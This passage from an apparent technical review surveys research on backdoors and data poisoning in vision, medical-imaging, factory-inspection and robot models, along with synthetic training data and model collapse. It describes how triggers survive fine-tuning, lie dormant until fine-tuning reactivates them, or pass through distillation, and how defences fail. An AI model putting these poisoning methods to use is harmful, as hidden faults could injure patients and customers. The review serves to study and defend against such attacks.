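The number of classes also matters. *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2020) tested an existing clean-label attack on models that name the action in a video. With 30% of the training videos in one class poisoned, the attack succeeded 47.2% of the time with ten kinds of action and 1.1% of the time with 101. A trigger calculated from a model trained on the clean data raised the success rate with 101 actions to 82.2%. Cholec80 has only seven phases, so a phase model may be closer to the ten-action case.

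The comparison with surgery is limited because the trigger would have to be inside the patient or in the video feed, where blood, smoke or an instrument could cover it. A common instrument would be easier to get into view but, like the side marker on X-rays, harder to turn into a trigger by poisoning data alone.

### Inspection models trained on good parts

Factories have plenty of photographs of good parts but few of defects, and can't foresee every defect. Many inspection models therefore train only on photographs of good parts and flag whatever looks different. *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Roth, Pemula and colleagues, 2021) introduced PatchCore, a widely used method of this kind.

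PatchCore uses an encoder trained on everyday photographs to turn each small patch of an image into a list of features. It stores a selection of the patches from good parts in a memory bank M. The score of a new patch p is its distance to the nearest stored patch:

score(p) = smallest value of ‖p − m‖ over all patches m in M

The part's score is essentially the highest score among its patches. On MVTec AD, a standard test with 15 kinds of objects and surfaces, PatchCore reached an AUROC of 99.6%. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen defective part gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing would give 50%.

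Suppose the factory sets the alarm threshold at 0.5. A scratched part arrives, and the nearest patch in the bank, a piece of smooth metal, is 0.9 away, so the alarm goes off. If someone had filed one scratched part as good when the factory built the bank, the nearest patch would be the stored scratch, only 0.1 away, and the part would pass.

Even a thousand other good parts don't dilute this mistake, because the score depends on the nearest patch, not on an average. A dent that scored 0.8 before would still score about 0.8, so a test with dented parts would not reveal the problem. The new scratch doesn't have to be in the same place, because PatchCore searches the whole bank.

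To save memory, PatchCore keeps only some of the patches, 10% in the experiments below, and chooses them to cover as much variety as possible. This makes the problem worse because a patch showing a scratch looks unlike the others and so has a good chance of being kept.

### Contaminating the "good" set

In *SoftPatch*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) moved defective images from the MVTec AD test set into the training set until they made up 10% of it. When the test used only other defects, PatchCore's AUROC was 98.4%, less than a point below its score with clean training data. When the test also included the moved images, AUROC fell to 68.3%, and for hazelnuts to 44.1%, which is worse than guessing. At contamination rates up to 15%, the score on tests that included the moved images dropped by as much as 40 points.

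Testing a model on defective images identical to those in its training set exaggerates the danger, since no two scratches are exactly alike. *SoftPatch+* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) slightly rotated, shifted or otherwise altered the defective images before adding them to the training set. The table shows AUROC on MVTec AD with 10% contamination and on VisA, a larger set of factory images, with 8%.

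| Method | MVTec AD, new defects | MVTec AD, returning defects | VisA, new defects | VisA, returning defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 98.4% | 77.8% | 94.4% | 74.6% |
| PaDiM | 94.3% | 85.0% | 81.7% | 79.2% |
| C-Flow | 93.9% | 92.7% | 89.4% | 85.8% |
| SoftPatch | 98.6% | 98.1% | 93.7% | 91.4% |
| SoftPatch+ | 98.2% | 97.6% | 93.3% | 91.0% |

PaDiM and C-Flow model the typical range of good features instead of storing individual patches, so a few bad patches have less influence. SoftPatch adds a filter to PatchCore. The filter compares patches from the same position in all the training images, discards the 15% that are most isolated, and weights the rest by how isolated they are. SoftPatch+ combines two measures of isolation to handle training sets with many defects.

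The altered images are still copies of the originals, so a real scratch of the same kind would match less closely. PatchCore's accuracy in a factory with recurring defects is probably between the values in its two columns.

Contamination could exceed 10% on a new production line where the model is trained on unsorted parts. *SoftPatch+* cites defect rates of up to 38.5% in some factories. PatchCore got much worse as contamination rose from 2% to 40%. *Memory-Distilled Selection for Noise-Robust Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports an AUROC of 99.2% on MVTec AD at 40% contamination. It builds many small memory banks from random fractions of the training data and uses the combined distances to pick out suspect images. *Leveraging Learning Bias for Noisy Anomaly Detection* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) splits the training set, trains a model on each part and uses the models' combined scores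 to discard images. Both methods resemble the partition-and-vote defence, but they give no guarantee.

These filters assume that defects are rare and differ from one another. SoftPatch measures how isolated a patch is from its six nearest neighbours. If a worn tool had left nearly the same scratch in the same place on seven parts labelled good, each scratch would have six close neighbours, and the filter might classify it as normal. An attacker could create such a group. The defects in MVTec AD look very different from one another, as Jiang and colleagues point out, so the tests above hardly cover this case.

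Jiang and colleagues found small scratches on many parts labelled as good in the training images for one product in the public BTAD benchmark. The test set for this product has many similar-looking defects. With no contamination added, SoftPatch scored 93.4% on this product and PatchCore 87.1%. SoftPatch's filter therefore helped with real labelling mistakes, but its score was well below the 99% or more that both methods reached on the other two products.

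*Isolating to Harness* (2025) notes that a strict filter discards good images along with the bad ones, so the model raises false alarms on good parts that resemble those good images. SoftPatch loses less good data because it discards patches rather than whole images.

Bad records can also enter after installation. In *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari, 2026), factory staff correct PatchCore's false alarms by adding patches from the rejected part to the bank. When the bank started with ten verified good parts, these corrections closed a median of 66% of the gap to a bank built from the full training set and significantly improved results in 12 of the 15 MVTec AD categories. To avoid storing duplicates, the method adds only patches that differ enough from those already stored, a condition a scratch would easily meet. If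 an inspector dismissed a real scratch as a false alarm, the correction could have the same effect as the misfiled part in the example.

### Deliberate attacks on inspection models

*BadSAD* (2024) presents what it calls the first backdoor attack on models that detect anomalies in images. The attack targets DeepSAD, which trains mostly on normal images and can also use a few labelled defects. The attacker adds a trigger to some normal images without changing their labels. Since every training image with the trigger is normal, the model learns to treat the trigger as a sign of normality, and a defective part that carries it can pass inspection. An inspector who checked the poisoned images would find good parts with correct labels, whereas the training image in the scratch example contains the defect itself.

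Many factories instead use supervised defect detectors, which learn from labelled examples of each defect. There appear to be no published poisoning attacks on these detectors, even from 2025 and 2026. *Dynamic Mask-Based Backdoor Attack Against Vision AI Models* (2026) describes a related attack, which plants a backdoor in a mushroom detector. But its attacker, like the one in BadNets, controls the whole training process and delivers the finished model.

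A supervised detector should tolerate a single misfiled scratch better than PatchCore, because training balances it against all the correctly labelled scratches. A few wrong labels could still do a lot of harm if the factory has only ten photographs of one type of crack, as with rare diseases. Some factories fill such gaps with generated defect images, which are another source of wrong records.

### Which mistakes would come to light

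A missed scratch has a fair chance of being discovered, because a customer may return the part. With PatchCore, an engineer can then photograph the part again and find the stored patch that gave the scratch a low anomaly score. If the factory recorded which image each patch came from, the engineer can identify the misfiled part. Internal cracks are less likely to be discovered this way, since the part may fail years later or not at all.

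Staff notice false alarms sooner than missed defects, because good parts pile up in the reject bin. This could make a model too lenient over time, as staff would correct many false alarms but rarely learn of a missed defect.

Surgeons would notice some mistakes immediately, such as an instrument without an outline or the wrong surgical phase on the screen. They are less likely to notice a tissue boundary that is slightly off, especially if they use the model because the boundary is hard to see. If a surgeon then cuts in the wrong place, the injury may look like a known complication of the operation. In a hypothetical case from Abtahi and colleagues, a poisoned model misses lung cancers in a pattern that looks like the result of existing inequalities in healthcare, so nobody suspects the model until a review of patient records years later.

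An investigator who suspected the surgical model would need both the video of the operation and the outlines the surgeon saw. Even then, the investigator would have no stored patch to look up, because the model produced the boundary from weights shaped by thousands of training frames.

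## Experiments on pretrained models that pass hidden faults on

If a developer downloads an encoder or VLA that already contains a backdoor, checking the fine-tuning data won't reveal it. Protection then depends on whether fine-tuning on clean data happens to erase the backdoor.

### Why fine-tuning erases some faults and leaves others

In the simple pneumonia classifier described earlier, an input t equals 1 if the image has a white square, and a weight v lowers the pneumonia score when it does. For each image, training changes v in proportion to

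(p − y) × t

where p is the predicted probability and y the label. In clean images t is 0, so v stays the same however many of them the developer uses. This backdoor would survive clean fine-tuning indefinitely, unless the training procedure also shrinks all weights a little at each step, as some do.

In a real network, the weights that respond to a trigger also process ordinary images. Fine-tuning on clean data adjusts these weights for the new task without training them to keep responding to the trigger, so it may break the backdoor as a side effect. A backdoor is therefore most likely to survive in weights that fine-tuning doesn't change.

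*Regula Sub-rosa* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that relies on developers freezing most of an encoder. At the time, Google and Facebook recommended in their tutorials that developers retrain only the last layer. The attack changes an encoder so that any image with the trigger produces nearly the same features as images of a target class, such as American stop signs. The released model has no output for that class, so testing the model can't expose the fault. When a developer fine-tunes it on American traffic signs, the new last layer learns to classify those features as "stop sign", so it classifies images with the trigger as stop signs too. In tests on digits, traffic signs, faces and irises, the attack succeeded 97% to 100% of the time.

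The attack failed when the developer retrained more of the network. Yao and colleagues planted the fault at the fourteenth layer of a 16-layer face recognition model, and retraining any earlier layer cut the attack success rate to 0%. Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) describe this in *Poison-then-Hide* as a drop from 99% to 0% when all layers can change. But retraining every layer takes more data, and with a fixed set of images the face model became less accurate as more layers changed. A hospital with a few hundred scans would have the same reason to keep most layers frozen.

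Accidental faults can persist as well. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022) found that biases in pretrained models tend to remain after fine-tuning, even if the new data doesn't contain them. *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2023) also found that models inherit biases, but that fairly small changes to the fine-tuning data could correct them, often with little loss of performance. This requires knowing what the bias is. Developers who suspect that a model underdiagnoses pneumonia in women can add suitable images of women, but they can't choose images to counter a trigger they don't know about.

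### A backdoor that appears after fine-tuning

Jin and colleagues designed their attack to survive retraining of the whole network. The attacker collects images for the task the victim will probably work on, and trains the encoder on both that task and a backdoor. The attacker then trains the encoder to ignore the trigger, a faint pattern that changes each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. The attacker releases the encoder with the backdoor dormant, and the victim's fine-tuning on clean data reactivates it. In a test with aerial and satellite images, the trigger worked 0.01% of the time before fine-tuning and 87% afterwards.

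It is not fully clear why the backdoor returns, and the paper's mathematics doesn't explain it. Encoders that had learned the expected task better before release generally had stronger backdoors after fine-tuning. Jin and colleagues suggest that the backdoor in these encoders shares features with the task and is therefore harder for fine-tuning to overwrite.

Their pathology test used Camelyon17, a public collection of lymph node images from several hospitals. They fine-tuned a poisoned ResNet-50 on clean images from three hospitals and tested it on images from a fourth, with a trigger meant to make it answer "no tumour". The attack success rate was 91.9% by the paper's usual measure and 71.8% by a stricter one.

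The first figure is the usual measure, the share of all images with the trigger that the model labels "no tumour", including images that show no tumour. The stricter measure uses only tumour images and counts only those where the trigger changed the model's answer. Suppose the test has 1,000 images with a tumour and 1,000 without, and the model misses 150 tumours even without the trigger. With the trigger, it labels 868 of the tumour images and 970 of the others "no tumour". The usual measure gives (868 + 970)/2,000, or 91.9%, and the stricter one gives (868 − 150)/1,000, or 71.8%. Using only tumour images but not subtracting the existing misses would give 86.8%.

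When there are only two classes, a failed attack can look moderately successful on the usual measure. In the same test, the attack by Yao and colleagues scored 57.0% on that measure but changed the model's answer for only 1.9% of tumour images.

The 71.8% is uncertain by about 12 points in either direction, based on five runs. It also depends on the encoder. With DINOv2, a newer encoder, the attack reached 71.5% by the usual measure and 40.5% by the stricter one. The best earlier attack on the ResNet-50 reached 63.3% by the stricter measure, so the new method's advantage in pathology is modest. Its advantage was much larger on aerial images.

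### What the attacker has to know

The attacker must anticipate the victim's task and the class to target. This is plausible for common tasks such as finding pneumonia, for which anyone can download X-rays. In the pathology test, the attacker's images came from the same public collection as the victim's, but the two sets did not overlap.

The attack can fail when the fine-tuning images differ too much from those used to poison the encoder. Jin and colleagues poisoned an encoder using photographs of house numbers. The trigger changed 45% of answers to the target digit when the encoder was fine-tuned on house numbers, but only 0.04% when it was fine-tuned on handwritten digits. The handwriting model was over 99% accurate, so it had learned its task even though the backdoor stayed inactive.

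Large amounts of clean data didn't necessarily stop the attack. In another test with house numbers, the victim had about 200 times as many images as the attacker, and the attack still succeeded 55% of the time. Correctly labelled copies of the attacker's images were far more effective. When the victim's data included all of them, the success rate fell from 99.6% to 0%, and with three quarters of them it averaged 7%. An attacker who took images from a popular public dataset would therefore risk losing the backdoor if the victim trained on the same dataset.

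Jin and colleagues tried seven defences on their aerial image models. CLIP-Inspector works only on CLIP-type models, so they tested it on those.

| Defence | Approach | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Looks for a small pattern that pushes images into one class | Flagged 1 of 5 fine-tuned models but named the wrong class |
| DECREE | Looks for a small pattern that makes features alike | Flagged none |
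| Fine-Pruning | Removes parts that clean images hardly activate | Success 20%, accuracy down from 93% to 62%; success back to 48% after more training |
| MIMIC | Trains the encoder to imitate a reference encoder | Success below 4%, then 7–47% after more training |
| DeDe | Rejects suspicious images | Rejected 79–89% of clean images |
| MARTINI | Reconstructs the trigger and trains the model to resist it | Success 82% after more training |
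| CLIP-Inspector | Reconstructs the trigger and repairs the model | Flagged 5 of 5 models; success 2%, accuracy 95% |

Several defences seemed to work until the model was trained again on clean data, so a hospital that repaired a model and later updated it would need to test it again. MIMIC did best with a clean encoder as its reference, but a developer who had a clean encoder could use that encoder instead. None of these tests used the pathology models, which might respond differently.

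### Robot models after fine-tuning

In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenVLA on several tasks to find the parts of a VLA that fine-tuning barely changes. The weights of the image encoder and the language model changed 100 to 1,000 times less than those of the parts that read the robot's own joint positions and produce its movements. Their attack, INFUSE, trains only the stable parts on poisoned demonstrations, using an object such as a blue mug as the trigger. The user then fine-tunes the model on clean demonstrations.

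The next table shows the share of tasks completed after this fine-tuning. The simulations used four groups of LIBERO tasks. On the real arm, the tasks were to knock an object over, cover it with a towel or put it in a box.

| Setting | Unpoisoned model | INFUSE, no trigger | INFUSE, trigger | INFUSE attack success | BadVLA attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 96.4% | 95.0% | 3.1% | 95.3% | 31.7% |
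| Real arm | 29.3% | 28.3% | 5.3% | 79.8% | 36.6% |

As in *SilentDrift*, the attack success rate is roughly the share of normal success lost to the trigger, but here it is reduced if the robot also gets worse without the trigger. The 79.8% rate on the real arm therefore means that the mug caused about 24 failures in 100 attempts, while another 71 attempts would have failed anyway. The simulation result is stronger evidence because the unpoisoned robot nearly always succeeded. In both settings, the measure counts any failure, whether or not the robot made the movement the attacker wanted.

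In simulation, the attack success rate after fine-tuning was 42.2% when the attacker poisoned the whole model, but 10.8% when the attacker poisoned only the parts that fine-tuning changes most. INFUSE also worked on two other VLAs, with average success rates of 85.9% and 91.7%.

In BadVLA's own paper, the backdoor mostly survived further clean training, so its low scores don't prove that fine-tuning always removes it. Zhou and colleagues say that BadVLA relies on the attacker having some influence over the user's fine-tuning, which may explain part of the difference in results. They also ran BadVLA themselves, to compare it with their own method.

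INFUSE still had a success rate above 87% after image compression, added noise, or resetting up to a fifth of the model's modules. The first two are weak tests, since a mug is still recognisable in a compressed photograph. A more informative test would be to retrain the stable parts with larger steps, or replace the image encoder, and see whether the robot could still do its job.

### Prompts copied between medical models

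A backdoor can also move from one model to another inside a learned prompt. *BAPLe++* tested this with two chest X-ray models (MedCLIP and BioMedCLIP) and two tissue-slide models (PLIP and QuiltNet). The researchers trained a backdoored prompt and its trigger on one model, copied both unchanged to the other model in the pair, and compared the result with a backdoor trained directly on that model.

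Backdoors copied from MedCLIP to BioMedCLIP lost less than 10 percentage points of their success rate, but those copied the other way became much weaker. BioMedCLIP may be easier to attack, since even a plain patch worked well on it in the original BAPLe study. Between PLIP and QuiltNet, transfer depended more on the dataset than on the direction. It was weakest on Kather, a set of bowel tissue images, and almost complete on DigestPath, a set of digestive tissue images.

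On DigestPath, however, the copied prompts also lost substantial clean accuracy. A hospital that tested such a prompt would probably reject it for poor performance without suspecting a backdoor. The attack success rate alone therefore overstates the risk, because the most dangerous prompt would keep both its accuracy and its backdoor.

*BAPLe++* also proposes a repair method, DePLe, which needs a small set of clean, labelled images. DePLe leaves the foundation model unchanged and trains a new prompt to classify these images correctly while pushing its text features away from those of the suspect prompt. The ranges below cover three datasets per model.

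| Model | Attack success before repair | Attack success after repair | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP | 99–100% | 5–33% | +2.0 to +7.0 points |
| BioMedCLIP | 100% | 31–54% | −5.9 to −0.7 points |
| PLIP | 96–98% | 21–47% | +0.3 to +6.5 points |
| QuiltNet | 82–96% | 52–67% | +0.2 to +6.9 points |

The repair nearly removed one backdoor, in MedCLIP on a COVID-19 dataset, but most of the others still partly worked. It generally worked better than four ways of altering the input image, such as blurring and compression, though on QuiltNet compression lowered the attack success rate more on two of the three datasets.

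Some of the attack's remaining successes may be ordinary mistakes. BioMedCLIP classified only about 36% of MIMIC-CXR images correctly after the repair, so it would sometimes give the attacker's target label by accident. The paper doesn't report how often a prompt trained only on clean images gives that label when the trigger is present. Comparing the repaired prompt with such a prompt would also show whether DePLe is better than discarding the suspect prompt and training a new one on the same clean images.

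### Distillation into a smaller model

A hospital or robot maker may want a smaller, faster model than the one it downloaded. It can make one by distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to reproduce the outputs of a large "teacher". Many developers have regarded distillation on clean images as a way to remove backdoors, because the student is never trained on the teacher's responses to the trigger.

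*Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this for four standard backdoors in classifiers of everyday photographs. The attacks succeeded 96% to 100% of the time in the teachers but less than 1% of the time in the students. But when the backdoor used a pattern that already occurs in many clean photographs, the students inherited it, and the attacks succeeded 95% to 99% of the time. The attacker had changed only the labels of 3% to 5% of the teacher's training images. The student then learned a little of the fault from the teacher's output on each clean photograph with the pattern.

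The fault disappeared when the distillation images contained no examples of the attacker's target class. Leaving out a class is rarely practical, though, because the student usually has to recognise it. Distillation would probably pass on accidental faults too. For example, if a teacher has learned to associate the mark from a portable X-ray machine with pneumonia, the student could learn the same mistake from clean X-rays, because the mark will appear in those as well.

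A student model can also learn a backdoor from a clean teacher. In *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, Ma (2025) added altered images that a clean teacher already misclassified as the target class, and the student learned a backdoor from the teacher's answers to these images. The same can happen in text models. In *Inherited or Learned?* (2026), Llama and Gemma students learned a backdoor almost as well from the poisoned data alone as with the teacher, whereas a smaller Qwen student needed the teacher.

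In on-policy distillation, a newer form, the student writes its own answers and the teacher supplies the probability of each possible next word. This looks safer because the student starts out giving normal answers and never receives a bad one to copy. Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested it on models that describe images in *As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing*, using teachers that refused to answer whenever an image contained the trigger.

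With one pair of LLaVA models, the student never learned to refuse when up to 5% of its training images had the trigger. The attack success rate averaged 4% at 7.5% and 99% at 10%. The other five pairs also went from no effect to a strong one over a narrow range of trigger percentages, though the threshold varied. The teacher's preference for refusing gradually makes the student more likely to refuse. Once the student starts producing refusals, the teacher reinforces them and they quickly become more common. A safety test run early in training, or with few triggered images, could therefore show no problem shortly before the backdoor appears.

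An attacker would normally have to get those triggered images into the student's data. Fu and colleagues also passed on a backdoor using clean public images and a texture trigger that covers the whole image, but this transfer was weaker.

### Models that label data for other models

A model can also pass on its faults through the training labels it produces. In self-training, a model labels new images and a later version learns from those labels. *Towards Understanding How Self-training Tolerates Data Backdoor Poisoning* (2023) points out that a backdoored model will most likely give the attacker's label to any image with the trigger. Removing the false labels and letting such a model relabel the images could therefore bring back the same errors.

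This can happen without an attacker. The developers of TotalSegmentator, a public set of CT scans with outlined organs, trained a network on a few manual outlines, used it to outline more scans, and corrected the results by hand. *CTARR* (2024) found outlines in the dataset that were far from the organs they were supposed to show, and anyone who trains a model on these scans also trains it on those errors. The paper attributes them to network mistakes that the reviewers missed, perhaps because they were looking only near the organ.

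Labelling models tend to repeat the same mistake on similar images, which makes their errors more harmful than random ones. In *Detecting and refurbishing ground truth errors during training* (2026), a network that outlines the heart in ultrasound images was fairly robust to random errors in its training outlines but performed much worse with systematic ones. *MambaX-Net* (2025) tested networks that outline the prostate in MRI scans, after shrinking some of the automatically produced training outlines. Networks that used one scan per patient got worse only when 80% of the outlines were faulty. Networks that also used an earlier scan were more sensitive, since they could carry a wrong shape forward from that scan.

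*Good Enough?* (2025) imitated this practice with seven labelling models and four medical datasets. Label quality was critical when developers used the resulting model directly, but fine-tuning the model on another task first largely made up for poor labels. This agrees with the finding that changes to fine-tuning data can correct biases. However, the result concerns general accuracy and is little evidence about backdoors, which could survive even after a model's ordinary performance recovers.

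### Routes compared

| Route | What survives | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Reusing an encoder with frozen layers (Yao and colleagues) | 97–100% attack success | Falls to 0% if the developer retrains layers before the fault |
| Fine-tuning a whole encoder (Jin and colleagues) | Trigger hides 71.8% of tumours at an unseen hospital | Attacker anticipates the task; correctly labelled copies of the poisoned images can erase the fault |
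| Fine-tuning a VLA (Zhou and colleagues) | 95.3% attack success in simulation, 79.8% on a real arm | Fault sits in parts that fine-tuning barely changes |
| Copying a prompt to another model (*BAPLe++*) | From nearly all of the backdoor to much less | Depends on the models, direction and dataset |
| Distillation on clean images (Lee and colleagues) | Under 1% for standard triggers, 95–99% for natural patterns | Images include the pattern and the target class |
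| On-policy distillation (Fu and colleagues) | From 0% to about 99% | Share of triggered images passes a threshold, 10% or less in some pairs |
| Automatic labelling (*Good Enough?*) | The labelling model's repeated mistakes | Most harmful if nobody fine-tunes the new model on better data |

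## Experiments on training with synthetic images

An image generator can pass its faults on to other models through the synthetic records they train on, much as a labelling model does through labels. Synthetic records cause three separate problems. Someone may present them as real. Developers may repeatedly train generators on generated images until the images lose their variety. An attacker may also poison a generator so that other models trained on its images acquire a backdoor.

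A generated X-ray presented as real can do harm even if the image is flawless, because its provenance is false. Suppose a team trains a generator on scans from one hospital and publishes the output as scans from another. A developer who trains a model on the real scans and tests it on the generated ones would conclude that the model works at both hospitals, although the test included no patients from the second. Visual inspection offers little protection because radiologists miss many generated X-rays. *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence* (2026) examines automatic screening of incoming datasets, with separate checks on image quality, origin and provenance. Some public tables of patient data also appear to be fabricated.

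### Why developers use synthetic images

Synthetic images can help when hospitals have few images of a rare disease, privacy rules restrict sharing, and experts need time to label images. The original dataset in *Feasibility of improving vocal fold pathology image classification with synthetic images* had 404 images, only four of which showed a granuloma, a benign growth. The researchers generated synthetic images and kept 4,180 after experts removed the deformed ones. The synthetic images even out the class sizes, but a generator can learn little about how granulomas vary from four real examples, and almost none are left for testing.

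Factories also have too few images of rare defects. In robotics, the problem is the time operators spend recording demonstrations. Bühler and Schutera had to record 400 to teach an arm to move one brick, whereas a simulator can produce them without a physical arm.

### Effects on medical classifiers

The largest experiment here is by Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*. They trained a generator on 68,000 MIMIC-CXR chest X-rays and their reports, and used it to produce about 565,000 X-rays, varying the patient's sex, race and age for each report. The table shows the AUROC of disease classifiers on real X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and four outside collections.

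| Training images | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | NIH | PadChest | VinDr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66,000 real | 77.2% | 70.0% | 66.1% | 72.1% | 64.1% |
| 565,000 synthetic | 75.6% | 71.5% | 70.2% | 75.3% | 63.5% |
| Both, mixed | 77.0% | 73.0% | 69.6% | 75.3% | 64.1% |
| Synthetic first, then real | 79.8% | 73.2% | 72.6% | 78.1% | 68.3% |

Mixing real and synthetic images helped on three of the four external datasets but not on MIMIC-CXR. Training on synthetic images first and then fine-tuning on real ones helped on all five datasets. With this order, a classifier needed fewer than 10,000 real images to match the one trained on all 66,000.

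The source of the improvement is less clear, because the generator was trained on the same collection and the synthetic images added no new patients. The more even mix of sexes and races may have helped. The classifier trained only on real images also started from weights trained on everyday photographs, so part of the gain may come from training on more X-rays. A comparison with a classifier first trained on other real X-rays would help settle this.

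Some synthetic images probably had wrong labels too. Moroianu and colleagues rejected images that didn't match the requested sex, race or age, but this check didn't cover the requested disease. An existing classifier recognised the diseases with an AUROC of 0.81 in synthetic images and 0.88 in real ones.

*AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (He, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared classifiers trained on 5,000 real or 5,000 synthetic chest X-rays, testing both on 500 real ones. Training on synthetic images lowered AUROC by 0.13 for lung lesions and by 0.08 for fractures and for fluid around the lungs. Adding 4,000 synthetic images to 1,000 real ones brought no consistent improvement. The test set is small for rare findings. If ten of the 500 X-rays showed a fracture, the standard error of the AUROC would be about 0.09, about as large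 as the reported loss.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In the experiment by Moroianu and colleagues, a synthetic image was also much less useful for training than a real one, since they needed at least 300,000 synthetic images to match the results of training on 66,000 real ones when they tested on outside collections.

Folguera-Profitós, Ramiro-Pareta and colleagues (2026) reviewed 160 studies in *Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images*. Adding synthetic images to real ones raised classifiers' AUROC by a median of 4.0% and their recall, the share of diseased patients they find, by 5.3%. These are relative changes, so a 4.0% rise would take an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. For models that draw outlines, the Dice score rose by 1.2% when synthetic images were added to real ones and fell by 10.2% when they replaced the real ones. Studies commonly used equal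 numbers of real and synthetic images, though several used two, five or ten synthetic images for each real one.

The reviewers rated only 60 of the 160 studies as having a low risk of bias. One concern was whether researchers had kept the generator's training data separate from the test data. If a generator has learned from the test patients, its images can leak information about them to the classifier and inflate the classifier's test score.

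Showing a model rare findings more often can also improve its performance, and this doesn't require new images. *LesionSCynth*, which inserts artificial lesions into spinal cord scans, controls for this effect by training comparison models on real scans only, with scans with and without lesions appearing equally often.

Improvement is even easier when the original classifier is weak. In *Generative artificial intelligence enables the generation of bone scintigraphy images*, the classifier trained on 181 real bone scans had an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.63 on four outside groups of patients, little better than guessing. The paper reports that synthetic scans improved generalisation, but this is weak evidence of how they would affect a classifier that already works.

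The most favourable result for replacing real images comes from a leukaemia study. *Synthetic bone marrow images augment real samples* replaced real training images with synthetic ones in steps of 10% until no real ones remained, and accuracy on real patients stayed stable. However, the classifiers were already pretrained, so they may have needed to learn less from the synthetic images. *One-shot synthesis of rare gastrointestinal lesions improves diagnostic accuracy and clinical training* (2025) generated images of each rare disease from a single example and reported better classification at low false-positive rates.

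### Simulated robots and generated defects

Many of the robot experiments described earlier used synthetic records, because the LIBERO demonstrations come from a simulator. But the tests also ran in the simulator, so the results don't show how well training on simulated data prepares a real robot arm.

In factory inspection, the risk depends on which images the developer generates. A supervised detector can learn from generated scratches if they resemble real ones. Generated images of good parts are riskier for PatchCore, because a scratch-like flaw in one could do the same harm as a scratched part mislabeled as good.

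### How repeated training loses variety

Model collapse is the decline of generators that train on generated data round after round. It needs no attacker. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, describe the training data in round t as

D_t = (1 − λ_t) D_0 + λ_t p_t

where D_0 is the real data, p_t is the output of the current generator and λ_t is the synthetic share. Common patterns become more common each round, and rare ones fade.

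A bell curve is the simplest generator that shows the effect. Suppose someone measures the width of 100 hearts, fits a normal distribution to the measurements, draws 100 new values from the fit, and repeats. The fitted variance is the average squared distance from the sample's mean. Because that mean comes from the same 100 values, it lies closer to them than the true mean does, and the variance comes out 1% too small on average:

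expected new variance = (1 − 1/100) × old variance

After 50 rounds, the expected variance is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, of the original. A few runs in which the variance grew by chance raise this average, and in half of all runs the variance ends below about 37%. Dividing by 99 instead of 100 when computing the variance removes the average loss, but half the runs still end below about 60%.

Rare cases are affected most. If a heart counts as enlarged when its width is more than two standard deviations above the original average, about 2.3% of hearts are enlarged at the start. When the variance falls to 61% of its original value and the mean stays the same, only 0.5% are.

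New real data limits the loss of variance. If 25 of the 100 values in every round are new real measurements, the expected variance settles at about 98% of the original, and with 10 it settles at about 95%. Xie and Hu likewise report that adding real data in each round can limit collapse.

Researchers disagree about how serious the problem is. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as it gets more data, but also the objection that many catastrophic scenarios rest on unrealistic training setups. Part of the dispute is about what counts as collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) calls a model collapsed if it does much worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data. A model can meet that definition without getting worse from one round of training to the next.

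### Repeated training on chest X-rays

He and colleagues tested the loop over four generations of chest X-ray generators. Each generator started from the same pretrained model and trained only on its predecessor's images. They measured image quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features of generated and real images and is zero for a perfect match. The FID rose from 22.9 in the first generation to 115.9 in the fourth. The share of male patients rose from 53% in the real data to about 70% in the generated images.

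Pneumonia and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) became much rarer in the images, while enlarged hearts and fluid around the lungs remained about as common. The abstract nevertheless lists fluid around the lungs among the findings that vanish. The team used a classifier to estimate which diseases the images showed, so some of the apparent loss could come from the classifier failing on blurred images.

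Including real images in the training data helped, but less than in the bell-curve example. With no real images, patients' apparent ages differed from the real distribution by 10.3 years on the paper's measure. The difference was 10.5 years with 25% real images, 8.6 with 50% and 7.6 with 75%. The bell curve loses variety only through random sampling, whereas an image generator also makes systematic mistakes, which the next generator can copy.

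He and colleagues made better use of real data by keeping the synthetic images closest to real ones and favouring unusual real images. With 25% real data, this selection improved image quality in the fourth generation by 40%, close to the result for 50% real data without selection. Training on up to five times as many synthetic images improved quality by only about 10%. The paper's FID scores for fourth-generation images made without real data range from 98 to 192, so these comparisons are meaningful only within each experiment.

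All these measurements concern the generators. He and colleagues showed that classifiers trained on synthetic images can do worse on real X-rays, but they give the losses for a single comparison, not for each generation. The numbers therefore don't show how quickly a classifier would deteriorate as the generator's variety shrinks.

Another of their experiments does show harm to a perception model. They trained a model to write reports using 9,781 real X-rays, then trained each successor on the same X-rays with its predecessor's reports. After four generations, the rate of falsely reassuring reports, which stated "no acute findings" despite a serious one, rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. Only the reports were synthetic, as happens when one model labels real images for another.

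The direction of that result is more reliable than its details. One passage says detection of collapsed lungs fell from 82% to 30%, while another says the model eventually reported a collapsed lung in 95% of all images. The experiment also left out radiologists, who would normally correct at least some of the reports before anyone reused them.

### Poisoned generators that backdoor a classifier

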